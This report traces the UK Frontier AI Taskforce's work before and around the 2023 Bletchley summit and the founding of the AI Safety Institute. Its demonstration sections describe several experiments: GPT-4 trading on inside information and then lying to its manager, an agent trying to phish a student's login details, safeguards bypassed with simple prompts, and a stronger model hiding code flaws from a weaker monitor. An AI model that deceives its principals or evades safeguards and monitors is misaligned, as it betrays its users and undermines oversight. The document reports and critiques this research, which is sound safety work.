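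The main benefit to Advai may have been to its reputation. The company had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, wrote that the partnership "gives validation" to Advai's technology, and the company's chief executive, David Sully, hoped for "an enduring relationship". Customers had few other ways to judge a young company in a new field, so the government's approval could have been worth more to Advai than the £122,870.

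ARC Evals separated from its parent organisation in late 2023 and became METR. It had a reputation among the leading developers before it worked with the Taskforce, and would probably have grown anyway as models became better at acting on their own. Apollo is more likely to have benefited from working with the Taskforce. It was new and little known when the Taskforce gave it an audience of ministers and company leaders, and it went on to test models for OpenAI before their release, though OpenAI might have found Apollo through its published research. Khlaaf moved to the AI Now Institute, which criticises the focus on existential risk, so at least one of the Taskforce's evaluators did not share the outlook that the Taskforce's critics complained about.

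*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) claims that an "organic ecosystem" of think tanks and companies, including Apollo and Faculty, has emerged around the institute and the Bletchley summit, and that it has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute has been a useful customer and a source of trained people. But the jobs and the money cannot all be due to the government, because Faculty was already nine years old when the summit took place, and many companies would have wanted someone to check their AI systems even without the summit.

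The way the institute now buys evaluations provides better evidence. In February 2024 DSIT ordered sets of test tasks, according to its *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024). That October the institute signed a £2.3 million contract for running a fund to buy outside evaluations, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number it had (Contracts Finder, 2025). A later notice on Find a Tender lists one contract for research and evaluations at £5 million, nearly four times what DSIT is known to have paid all the partners in 2023.

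## What the Taskforce put before the summit

Much of the partners' work that autumn was for the first day of the summit. On 1 November, members of the Taskforce gave delegates ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government had published a discussion paper on similar risks six days earlier. The Taskforce was responsible for the demonstrations, but there is much less evidence that it contributed to the paper.

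Before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce hoped the demonstrations would "raise awareness of frontier AI risk" and of the need to act together before more capable models arrived. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth wrote that the aim had been to "ground the discussion in the evidence" and to show that a government could learn to test these systems. These aims conflict a little, because the best way to raise awareness is to show a model's most alarming behaviour, while a fair picture of the evidence would also include the attempts that failed.

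The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave the fullest account of the demonstrations when it described its approach to evaluations that February. It wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research". Some of the material was the partners' own research, and the Taskforce's researchers had produced the rest, alone or with a partner.

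### Misuse

The institute published four findings from its research on misuse but didn't specify which of them the delegates saw. For one, security experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks, such as finding a flaw in a system or stealing data from it, and scored language models on each task against what an expert could do. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This was an informed guess about uplift, because they relied on their own judgement and had no comparison group working without a model. Also in the misuse research, researchers used a model to invent a highly convincing social media user who could have spread disinformation on a simulated network, and they could have produced thousands more with little extra effort.

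The researchers also compared language models with web search and found that the two usually gave about the same information. The models were sometimes faster, and in some cases they could coach a user or troubleshoot problems, which a search engine cannot do. The models were also often wrong, so a novice who trusted them might do worse than one who did not use them.

Faculty tested the safeguards that developers build into models to stop misuse. Its researchers bypassed them immediately with basic prompts and obtained help with a "dual-use" task, one with both peaceful and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and required little skill. Sometimes the researchers needed no workaround because the safeguards did not react to a harmful request. The finding that safeguards could be bypassed was the firmest of the misuse results, since a single success proves that a safeguard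 can fail. Although the safeguards were weak in 2023, most of what they were meant to withhold was available elsewhere.

### Harm to society

Taskforce researchers repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators produce stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and used the first 12 images from each, so they could not pick the worst. The newer models made better pictures but were still biased. Some produced mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

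The researchers then designed their own test. They invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career for each. To look for bias, they changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%.

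The test was well designed. The two versions of the teenager differed only in their parents, so the parents' wealth almost certainly caused the difference. It also concerned a harm that chatbots could already have been doing, which critics had accused the summit of ignoring. But the institute gave figures for only one teenager, probably a striking example, and did not name the model.

### Loss of control

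Three partners supplied the material on loss of control. Together, their experiments formed an argument that AI agents can already carry out parts of a plan, that they may deceive the people they work for, and that those people may not be able to supervise them.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, contributed unpublished work. Its researchers told an AI agent to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered, and gave it no other instructions. The agent made a plan, and in one run it researched the student accurately and wrote an email asking for his details, but it could not complete all the steps for setting up an email account and a fake university website. The institute concluded that agents of this kind regularly got stuck and were not good enough at fooling people.

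Apollo Research's experiment got the most attention. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Taskforce members presented the experiment, which used GPT-4. Apollo's researchers had the model manage a fictional company's investments, gave it tools for trading shares and sending emails, and told it that insider trading was illegal. One invented employee then warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a merger that would raise a share price.

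GPT-4 bought the shares 70% of the time. In one run it reasoned that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". When its manager asked whether it had used inside information, it frequently lied, though nobody had told it to. It first reasoned in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* says that GPT-4 "doubles down" when asked explicitly about the trade.

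Redwood Research tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Its researchers had a highly capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and told a weaker model to look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use a trusted but weaker model to check a stronger one, although the result must depend on which models the researchers paired and how well the stronger one hid its flaws. The institute called the experiment a simple proof of concept.

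### Unpredictable progress

The institute did not publish a separate account of the session on unpredictable progress, but one of its misuse findings would have been relevant. Its researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. That rise was fast but not necessarily unpredictable, and answering questions about microbes is much easier than growing them in a laboratory.

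### How far a demonstration counts as evidence

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had to search for a scenario like the trading experiment, that models would not behave this way in most situations, and that the lie was "more of an accident" than a plot. The 70% is therefore the rate in one scenario that the researchers found by looking for bad behaviour. It shows that the model can behave this way, but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary use.

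Critics have also questioned whether the experiment showed deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and then deny it, without intending to mislead anyone. To rule this out, he would compare how strongly a model favours two kinds of false statement: denying a trade it made, which protects its gains, and admitting to a trade it did not make, which does not.

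Shkolnikov also objects that Apollo's researchers gave GPT-4 its role and objective, and that changing their instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had a motive of its own, but it is less reassuring in practice, because a bank using a model as a trader would also give it a role and tell it to make money. The coin-tossing machine also doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote in its notepad that it should conceal the trade, though researchers disagree about how far such notes reveal what caused a model's answer.

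Some of the best criticism of this kind of evidence came from inside the institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not check how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising. Because Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of scheming seriously, they want researchers to rely less on anecdotes and to include control conditions, in which the suspected cause of the behaviour is absent.

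A demonstration is still good evidence that something can happen. In 2023 a minister might reasonably have doubted that a chatbot would lie to its user without being told to. One convincing case was enough to answer that doubt, though it could not show how urgent the problem was.

The AI Security Institute has since done more to measure how often models misbehave. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The results from Bletchley Park are also out of date. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and at about half of them two years later.

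Most of the partners' results would probably have become public without the Taskforce, since METR, Apollo and Redwood all published papers on their work. The Taskforce added its own research on bias and biology, and presented this and the partners' results to ministers who were unlikely to read the papers. DSIT's officials could have invited the partners to speak, but would have found it hard to tell which results were sound.

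### The discussion paper

The UK government published three papers on 26 October, the day Sunak gave a speech on AI. The main one was *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), which it later retitled *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. The original subtitle, "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", states the paper's conclusion. The government acknowledged in the introduction that it had concentrated on evidence for risks.

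The paper begins by describing what models could do in 2023. They could write working code, pass school exams and summarise long documents, but they also stated falsehoods with confidence and lost track of long tasks. A developer could turn a model into an agent by adding software that prompted it to plan and gave it tools such as a web browser, though these agents often got stuck in loops. The government warned that tests might underestimate a model's abilities, because people could cheaply improve the model afterwards with better prompts and tools.

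The government argued from past trends that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in ten years, or almost sixfold a year. Each year, better training methods had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result, and the amount of training data had grown by more than 50%. If these trends continued beyond 2030, a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of pounds, and developers would need more good data than they could easily get from the internet.

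Researchers had also found "scaling laws", formulas that use the amount of computing power and data used to train a model to estimate how well it will predict the next word. Models that are better at this tend to do better at other things, so researchers can forecast average performance across many tasks fairly well, but they cannot forecast which particular skills a larger model will gain. The Taskforce probably meant this by unpredictable progress.

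The government then described six problems that could make many risks worse. Three were technical: developers cannot foresee everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, nobody has a reliable way to test whether one is safe, and it is hard to track what happens to a model after release. The other three were economic and institutional: there were no established safety standards, a few companies might come to dominate the market, and developers had too little incentive to invest in safety. The government compared this last problem to climate change, because a company that causes harm does not bear the full consequences.

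It divided the harms themselves into three groups:

- **Societal harms:** unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias.
- **Misuse:** help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.
- **Loss of control:** people hand over more and more decisions until they cannot take them back, or AI systems actively increase their own influence.

The government reasoned that an AI system would need both a disposition to take control and the ability to overcome whatever people did to stop it. No system in 2023 had that ability. A criminal could give a system the disposition, or the disposition could arise by accident if developers failed to give the system the goals they intended.

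Alignment researchers' ideas are easy to recognise here. The government called recommendation algorithms that promote extremist content "misaligned" and wrote that bias could also be seen as "a kind of alignment problem". Its March white paper had mentioned existential risk only briefly.

The government also reported a good deal of disagreement. Experts differed on how much AI would add to the danger of biological weapons, and studies had not yet properly compared models with web search. In some surveys of AI researchers, the typical respondent saw more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but the government added that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within 20 years. It described catastrophic loss of control as a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and noted the view that worrying about it distracts from present harms.

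Some readers still understood the message to be stronger. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of an alignment start-up, said the government had made "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity".

### Who wrote it, and who only commented

The paper's title page and acknowledgements do not name an author. *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) attributed the paper to DSIT. The Science Media Centre attributed it to the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and wrote one of the other two papers. DSIT is the more likely author because it organised the summit and the paper's web page gives a DSIT contact address.

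The Taskforce was part of DSIT, so its researchers may have drafted or checked some of the paper, but there is no public evidence that they did. Hogarth did not mention the paper in the progress report he published four days later. In the next one, he credited the demonstrations to "our Frontier AI Taskforce" and the paper to "the UK government". He was usually quick to list the Taskforce's achievements, so the paper was probably not mainly its work.

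Eight outside experts reviewed the paper:

- Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who were also on the Taskforce's advisory board
- Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist
- William Isaac, a researcher at Google DeepMind
- Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models
- Alexander Babuta, a security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute
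- John McDermid, a professor of safety engineering at York

The panel included sceptics as well as people worried about catastrophe. Narayanan, for example, is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. This may help explain why the paper reports so much disagreement. But the reviewers only provided comments, which the government could ignore. The government stated that the paper did not represent the reviewers' views, and the paper did not represent government policy either. Bengio's and Christiano's comments are the clearest known link between people connected with the Taskforce and the paper, but the government could have asked both men for comments without a Taskforce.

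### The two companion papers

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak called publishing an assessment by the intelligence services a "highly unusual step". He was referring to *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a short government paper that drew partly on intelligence assessments. Hogarth later wrote that the government had released previously classified information.

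The analysts looked only about 18 months ahead and used terms such as "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability. They expected AI to speed up and enlarge existing threats more than create new ones. They thought cyberattacks, fraud and other digital crime would be the most serious threats until 2025. They considered it unlikely (25 to 35%) that AI would fully automate hacking by then, and almost certain (at least 95%) that terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would still have trouble getting materials. They did not discuss loss of control. Officials could therefore warn ministers about misuse without help from alignment researchers.

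*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, looked further ahead, to 2030. The Office consulted more than 50 experts and described five possible scenarios. In the first, open-source developers release powerful agents that some people use for attacks. In the second, AI takes many jobs. In the third, moderately capable AI is everywhere and there is a great deal of crime. In the fourth, a company claims to have built artificial general intelligence, and testers cannot tell whether it is behaving well only because it can detect that it is being tested. In the fifth, AI falls short of expectations. The Office wrote that these were not predictions, and it deliberately left out pleasant futures so that policymakers would practise on difficult ones.

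The Office expressed more suspicion of the industry than appeared in the main paper. It pointed out that many of the experts who thought artificial general intelligence was near had a commercial interest in it. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential risk, but added that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

The Office had started this research in April 2023, two months before Hogarth took up his post, so the delegates would probably have had a government paper that took existential risk seriously even if the Taskforce had never hired an alignment researcher.

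## What the summit agreed and how much can be traced to the Taskforce

Five results of the summit could owe something to the Taskforce: the first day's round tables on risk, the Bletchley Declaration, the safety policies that AI companies published beforehand (along with a government list of good practices), a statement on government testing of models, and an international scientific report. Hogarth's team helped prepare the summit, but so did many other people, most of whom had more say over what governments would sign.

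### Who set the agenda

Sunak chose two representatives to prepare the summit, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black. Black had led British negotiations at the G7 and G20 and was at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on leave from the civil service. Their talks with other countries and AI companies began in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). A team of DSIT civil servants worked with Clifford and Black. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he was in contact with the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly at first and then daily.

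*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, says Britain, the host, had "considerable license" to develop an agenda that suited its own goals. But Britain had to negotiate the wording of a joint declaration with other governments. Its officials circulated drafts and travelled to China, the United States and the European Union to do so.

The Taskforce took some part in this diplomacy. Hogarth wrote in October that the Taskforce and the summit team had dealt with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level, but he did not say which team had done what. Matt Warman, a former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that the summit had succeeded partly because of Clifford and Hogarth. Clifford also connected the two teams as vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board.

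The negotiators could also promote the Taskforce itself. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reports that Sunak's advisers were proposing a global role for it. Britain could point to a working team when it asked other governments to take testing seriously.

### Four tests for a claim of influence

With so many people involved, it is easy to credit the Taskforce with anything it agreed with. Four questions help to check such a claim:

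- Did the Taskforce's work come first? It can't have been the source of an idea that ministers had already adopted.
- Were its people in the room when others wrote or negotiated the text?
- Does the wording match what the Taskforce or its partners had written?
- Is there another likely source, such as a company, another government or researchers with no role in the Taskforce?

The Taskforce's influence on the summit is hard to trace because publication dates may hide months of private discussion, and people can attend a meeting without changing anyone's mind. Matching wording is also weak evidence if everyone in the field uses it. For example, *Managing AI Risks* (Maharaj, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) warned of social harms, malicious uses and loss of control, the same three groups as in the government's discussion paper. Bengio and Krueger both co-wrote it, but by October 2023 many people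 were grouping the risks this way.

### The risk round tables

The government at first planned to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction first published on 25 September. Officials wrote that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

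By 16 October, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023) had separate round tables on four subjects: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Two weeks later, Hogarth announced demonstrations on the same four subjects. The programme came first, at least in public, so the Taskforce probably fitted its demonstrations to it. This would explain why the Taskforce included unpredictable advances, although it had announced no partner to work on that subject and had less to show for it than for the other three.

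The addition of societal harm is harder to explain. The Taskforce had announced in early September that the Collective Intelligence Project would help it develop tests of social effects, more than two weeks before officials left these effects out of the summit's main focus. Somebody on Hogarth's team may have argued for putting them back, but the change could also have come from Donelan's meetings with civil society groups or from public criticism that the agenda was too narrow.

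There is better evidence that the Taskforce influenced the discussions at the summit itself. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, told the MPs that its early work had "animated" the round tables, although much of it had not been peer reviewed. The UK government published the chairs' summaries of the round tables as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In the misuse session, participants concluded that models like GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers. In the session on loss of control, they noted that current systems generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal. Both conclusions fit the Taskforce's demonstrations, in which models gave novices limited help and METR's agent got stuck.

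Participants in the loss-of-control session found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. That wording came from the Government Office for Science's paper on future risks, so even when a summit conclusion exactly matches a British government document, the Taskforce may not be its source.

None of the eight session chairs came from the Taskforce. Ministers from Canada and Singapore, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the four sessions on risk. The summary of the session chaired by Singapore's minister included a suggestion that governments might need to impose restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". The Declaration did not include this suggestion.

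### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They said that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them, and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and promised to cooperate on research and meet again. The Declaration was not a treaty and created no legal obligations, as Clifford confirmed to the MPs.

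Its wording changed during the negotiations. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted from a draft dated 16 October:

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
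| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| What governments should develop | "clear evaluation metrics", tools for safety testing, public sector capability | "appropriate evaluation metrics", tools for safety testing, public sector capability |

The draft wording on loss of control resembled the discussion paper, in which the government described AI systems that actively increase their own influence. In the final version, the countries dropped the suggestion that an AI system might seek power and described a design failure instead, which is easier for a sceptical government to accept. The new wording was a weaker warning, but it included the word "alignment", so alignment researchers could still recognise their subject.

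The Taskforce should not be credited with the word "alignment", however, because it was a standard term at the leading AI companies by 2023 and British officials had used it in their March white paper. The European Commission was also pressing for an agreed approach that covered loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Milligan and Deutsch. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech that September. The Commission took part in the negotiations and could withhold its agreement, so it was in a much stronger position to influence the outcome than a researcher in DSIT.

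Many people outside the Taskforce also wanted the summit to address misuse. *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reports that by 25 September British officials were already touring the world to seek a joint statement. The Taskforce had been working on cyberattacks since July, so it could have contributed to the officials' case, but the intelligence agencies were also assessing the same threats themselves.

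The commitment to public sector testing is the part of the Declaration that most resembles the Taskforce. It was in the October draft, and nearly everything in it survived. Britain was asking other countries to build what it had already started building. Hogarth's team did not necessarily originate the commitment, because in June, before Hogarth started, Sunak had already made evaluating and monitoring AI risks a purpose of the summit. But the Taskforce gave Britain an example to offer, and other governments could more easily agree to develop public sector capability once they had seen that researchers would join a government team.

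Clifford told the MPs that, before the process started, the countries had disagreed about how to define frontier AI. He said the hardest questions were about open-source models, whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety, and countries that would use AI but not make it. The Taskforce's demonstrations could not have settled these questions, because they are mostly disputes about values and economic interests. Without the Taskforce, Britain would very probably still have got a declaration with similar warnings.

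### Company policies and the list of good practices

Before the summit, DSIT asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). It listed practices that companies could adopt and that readers could compare with the companies' policies, but it was not government policy.

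Much of this repeated voluntary commitments that seven companies, including all six of these, had made at the White House in July. Six of DSIT's nine areas largely matched those commitments: testing and red-teaming, sharing information, protecting models from theft, reporting vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated material and researching risks. The other three were monitoring misuse, controlling the data used in training, and "responsible capability scaling".

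Responsible capability scaling has the most plausible link to the Taskforce. On 26 September ARC Evals, a Taskforce partner, published a proposal for "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make its existing protections inadequate, and tests for them as it trains more capable models. If it finds one before better protections are ready, it stops until they are. Three weeks later DSIT announced a summit round table on "Responsible Capability Scaling", to cover risk thresholds and "pre-commitments to specific risk mitigations". Both the name and the idea closely resemble ARC Evals' proposal.

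Anthropic had published a policy of this kind on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published the idea. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, so the idea seems to have come from the non-profit rather than from a company. OpenAI was also preparing a policy on dangerous capabilities that autumn. By the time DSIT wrote its list, at least one company had put the idea into practice, which probably made it easier to ask the others to follow.

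Governance researchers were another source. The *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes a survey in which experts from companies, universities and civil society largely agreed on what frontier developers should do to manage risks. GovAI shared the results with British policymakers. Several of its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for regulating frontier AI systems. During 2023 GovAI wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to DSIT, and spoke at the summit.

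Researchers in the same funding network as the Taskforce's partners could reach DSIT's officials without going through Hogarth, so the Taskforce was not their only route into government. GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had also paid for much of the partners' work. ARC Evals could reach officials through Anthropic, which was already using its framework and talking to the British government directly. Officials wrote that their list of practices brought together ideas from research institutes, universities, companies and civil society, but they did not trace each practice to its source.

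ARC Evals therefore probably had a good deal of influence on one of the nine areas. The Taskforce may have been how its proposal reached the summit team, though the idea would quite likely have got there anyway. The deadline came from the summit itself and may have mattered more than the content. Companies that had not yet written down their policies had a reason to do so by the end of October, because they knew their rivals would be publishing on the same day.

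*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the companies' policies with the government's list of 42 practices and found that they fell short. At the summit, participants in Donelan's round table concluded that company policies needed to improve within "months, not years" and could not replace government standards. Such policies have since become common. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reported that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, though it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

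### The statement on testing models

On the second day Sunak met a smaller group, made up of the leaders of ten countries and the EU and the heads of the main AI companies. China was not there. Clifford told the MPs that this had always been the plan, because the session was about intrusive security testing by countries that already cooperated on security, and because Chinese companies did not serve Western customers.

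The summit produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Sunak issued as chair. Governments accepted an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing teams, work towards shared standards and share results where it was safe to do so. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and significant harm to society.

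Clifford described this to the MPs as a "landmark agreement" in which companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The published text is weaker. In it, the participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but no company promised to hand over a model. Clifford also acknowledged that the agreement was not binding.

The strongest textual evidence connecting the Taskforce with anything the summit agreed is one sentence that closely matches the Taskforce's writing. On 30 October, the Taskforce called it critical that new models be "rigorously and independently assessed for harmful capabilities before and after they are deployed". Three days later, the summit's participants called it critical that the risks of new models be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", including by evaluating for harmful capabilities. The rest of the two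 sentences is nearly identical.

The summit team may have used the Taskforce's wording, or Hogarth may have taken his sentence from a draft statement already in circulation. Either way, the two teams were sharing text in the last week of October. The one important difference is that the summit statement leaves out the word "independently". The participants called for "external evaluations" elsewhere in the statement, so they kept the idea, but a company may have preferred not to repeat it.

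Sunak also told reporters at the end of the summit that companies should not be "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used in September. The expression is common in Britain, so the shared wording proves little by itself.

The principle behind the statement was older than the Taskforce's research team. Sunak had announced in June that three companies would give Britain access to their models, and the White House commitments in July included testing by outside experts. Hogarth's recruits made it possible for Britain to act on the principle. The new institute's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the models of 2024, which would hardly have been believable if DSIT had still employed only one frontier AI researcher. The United States announced its own institute that week, so other governments might have agreed to something similar without the British team. But without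 that team, Britain could not have offered in the statement to help them develop their testing.

### The international scientific report

While Sunak met the companies, ministers from all the attending countries, including China, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. They wanted a shared account of the science before the next summit, which South Korea was to host about six months later. The report would summarise existing research but not recommend policies. Each country would nominate an expert, and a small secretariat in DSIT would do much of the writing.

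The British government had proposed an annual report of this kind in a paper accompanying the October draft of the Declaration. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists summarise the evidence on climate for governments. Von der Leyen had called for something similar for AI, as Clifford pointed out to the MPs. There is no sign that the idea came from the Taskforce.

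The evidence of the Taskforce's influence is more specific for the choice of chair than for the summit's other results. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that Britain had commissioned Bengio, who had joined the Taskforce's advisory board two months earlier. Within a week of the summit, Mian, a senior official, told the MPs that the board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio".

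Bengio might have got the job anyway. His reputation would have put him on any list of candidates, and he already sat on the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. But he also had to accept the job and produce, within six months, a report that dozens of governments could support. Clifford said Britain had wanted him partly because he saw the urgency and felt able to commit to that timetable. Two months of working with British officials may have made him more willing to commit, and made them more confident that he would deliver.

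The report has continued, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in early 2026. According to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, 100 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD contributed to the first. The second had the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu among its senior advisers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Bengio still chairs the report, and it may be the largest effect of his place on Hogarth's board, which had few other visible effects.

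### The civil society objection

More than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter that October. Computer Weekly reports that they complained it focused on speculative future risks instead of existing harms, excluded workers, and was dominated by big companies. Algorithms were already helping to decide who got a loan and who lost a job, and the people affected were not represented at the summit.

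The complaint is about the definition of safety as well as the guest list. A government that defines safety as the safety of the most advanced models also decides whose knowledge counts. Only a few companies had built such models and only a few researchers had tested them, so they became the natural experts. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm knows a great deal about AI, but little about whether GPT-4 can copy itself. The definition largely excluded unions, whether or not the organisers disliked them.

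The focus also suited the companies, because voluntary tests were less of a burden than binding rules. Some of these companies were helping to decide what safety meant.

The government's main reply was that it had chosen the focus to fill a gap. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on bias, misinformation and other harms, and no international meeting had yet dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models. In a press release setting out the government's case, Hogarth said the summit had focused on frontier AI "very deliberately", because these were the most capable models.

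Officials could also point out that one of the eight round tables was about societal harm. The Taskforce opened that session with its findings on biased careers advice. Participants warned of "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality" from existing frontier AI, and asked governments to bring ordinary citizens into their advisory boards. The leaders then included significant societal harms in the testing statement, although Clifford had described the statement as being about extreme risks. Mian told the MPs that the supposed split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about the future was "massively oversold".

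People could also take part in events outside the summit. DSIT held four official events beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. During summit week, the AI Fringe brought a wider range of speakers to events in London and around the country. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose staff attended, thought the Fringe did a good job of representing more topics and perspectives.

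Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), arguing that the "alternative was not a better event" but nothing at all. That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted Sunak to cancel, but a less convincing one to the unions, who wanted different people to attend. DSIT had planned for around 100 participants and about 150 came, so there was evidently some space. People can speak at a fringe event, but the ministers they most need to persuade may not be there.

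The argument about filling a gap is stronger internationally than in Britain. Officials had written in their introduction to the summit that Britain was dealing with bias and similar risks through its white paper. A week after the summit, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, asked Mian what that involved in practice. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms, but the white paper did not mention it, and by Clark's count it had produced six reports in more than a year. President Biden had just issued an executive order, and his officials were drafting detailed rules for agencies that used AI in policing, immigration and housing. Mian replied that existing British regulators had the powers they needed.

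The Taskforce was only partly responsible for the summit's focus on frontier models. Ministers had decided the summit's purpose before most of the Taskforce's researchers arrived, and other DSIT teams were in charge of regulating everyday uses of AI. Hogarth defended the focus, but his team also gave the summit more evidence on social harm than officials had planned for in September.

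## How the Taskforce's work became the institute's testing remit

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In that day's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers described this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". A temporary team could work on whatever Hogarth and the Prime Minister thought most urgent, but a permanent one needed a written remit. DSIT set out the main points of the remit in the founding paper it presented to Parliament, and the institute added the details in February 2024.

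### The founding paper

DSIT gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to help governments, companies, researchers and the public exchange information. It expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
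- Societal impacts, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy, bias, and damage to democracy.
- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards work and how they could fail.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive people, copy itself, adapt when people intervene, or help build more powerful AI.

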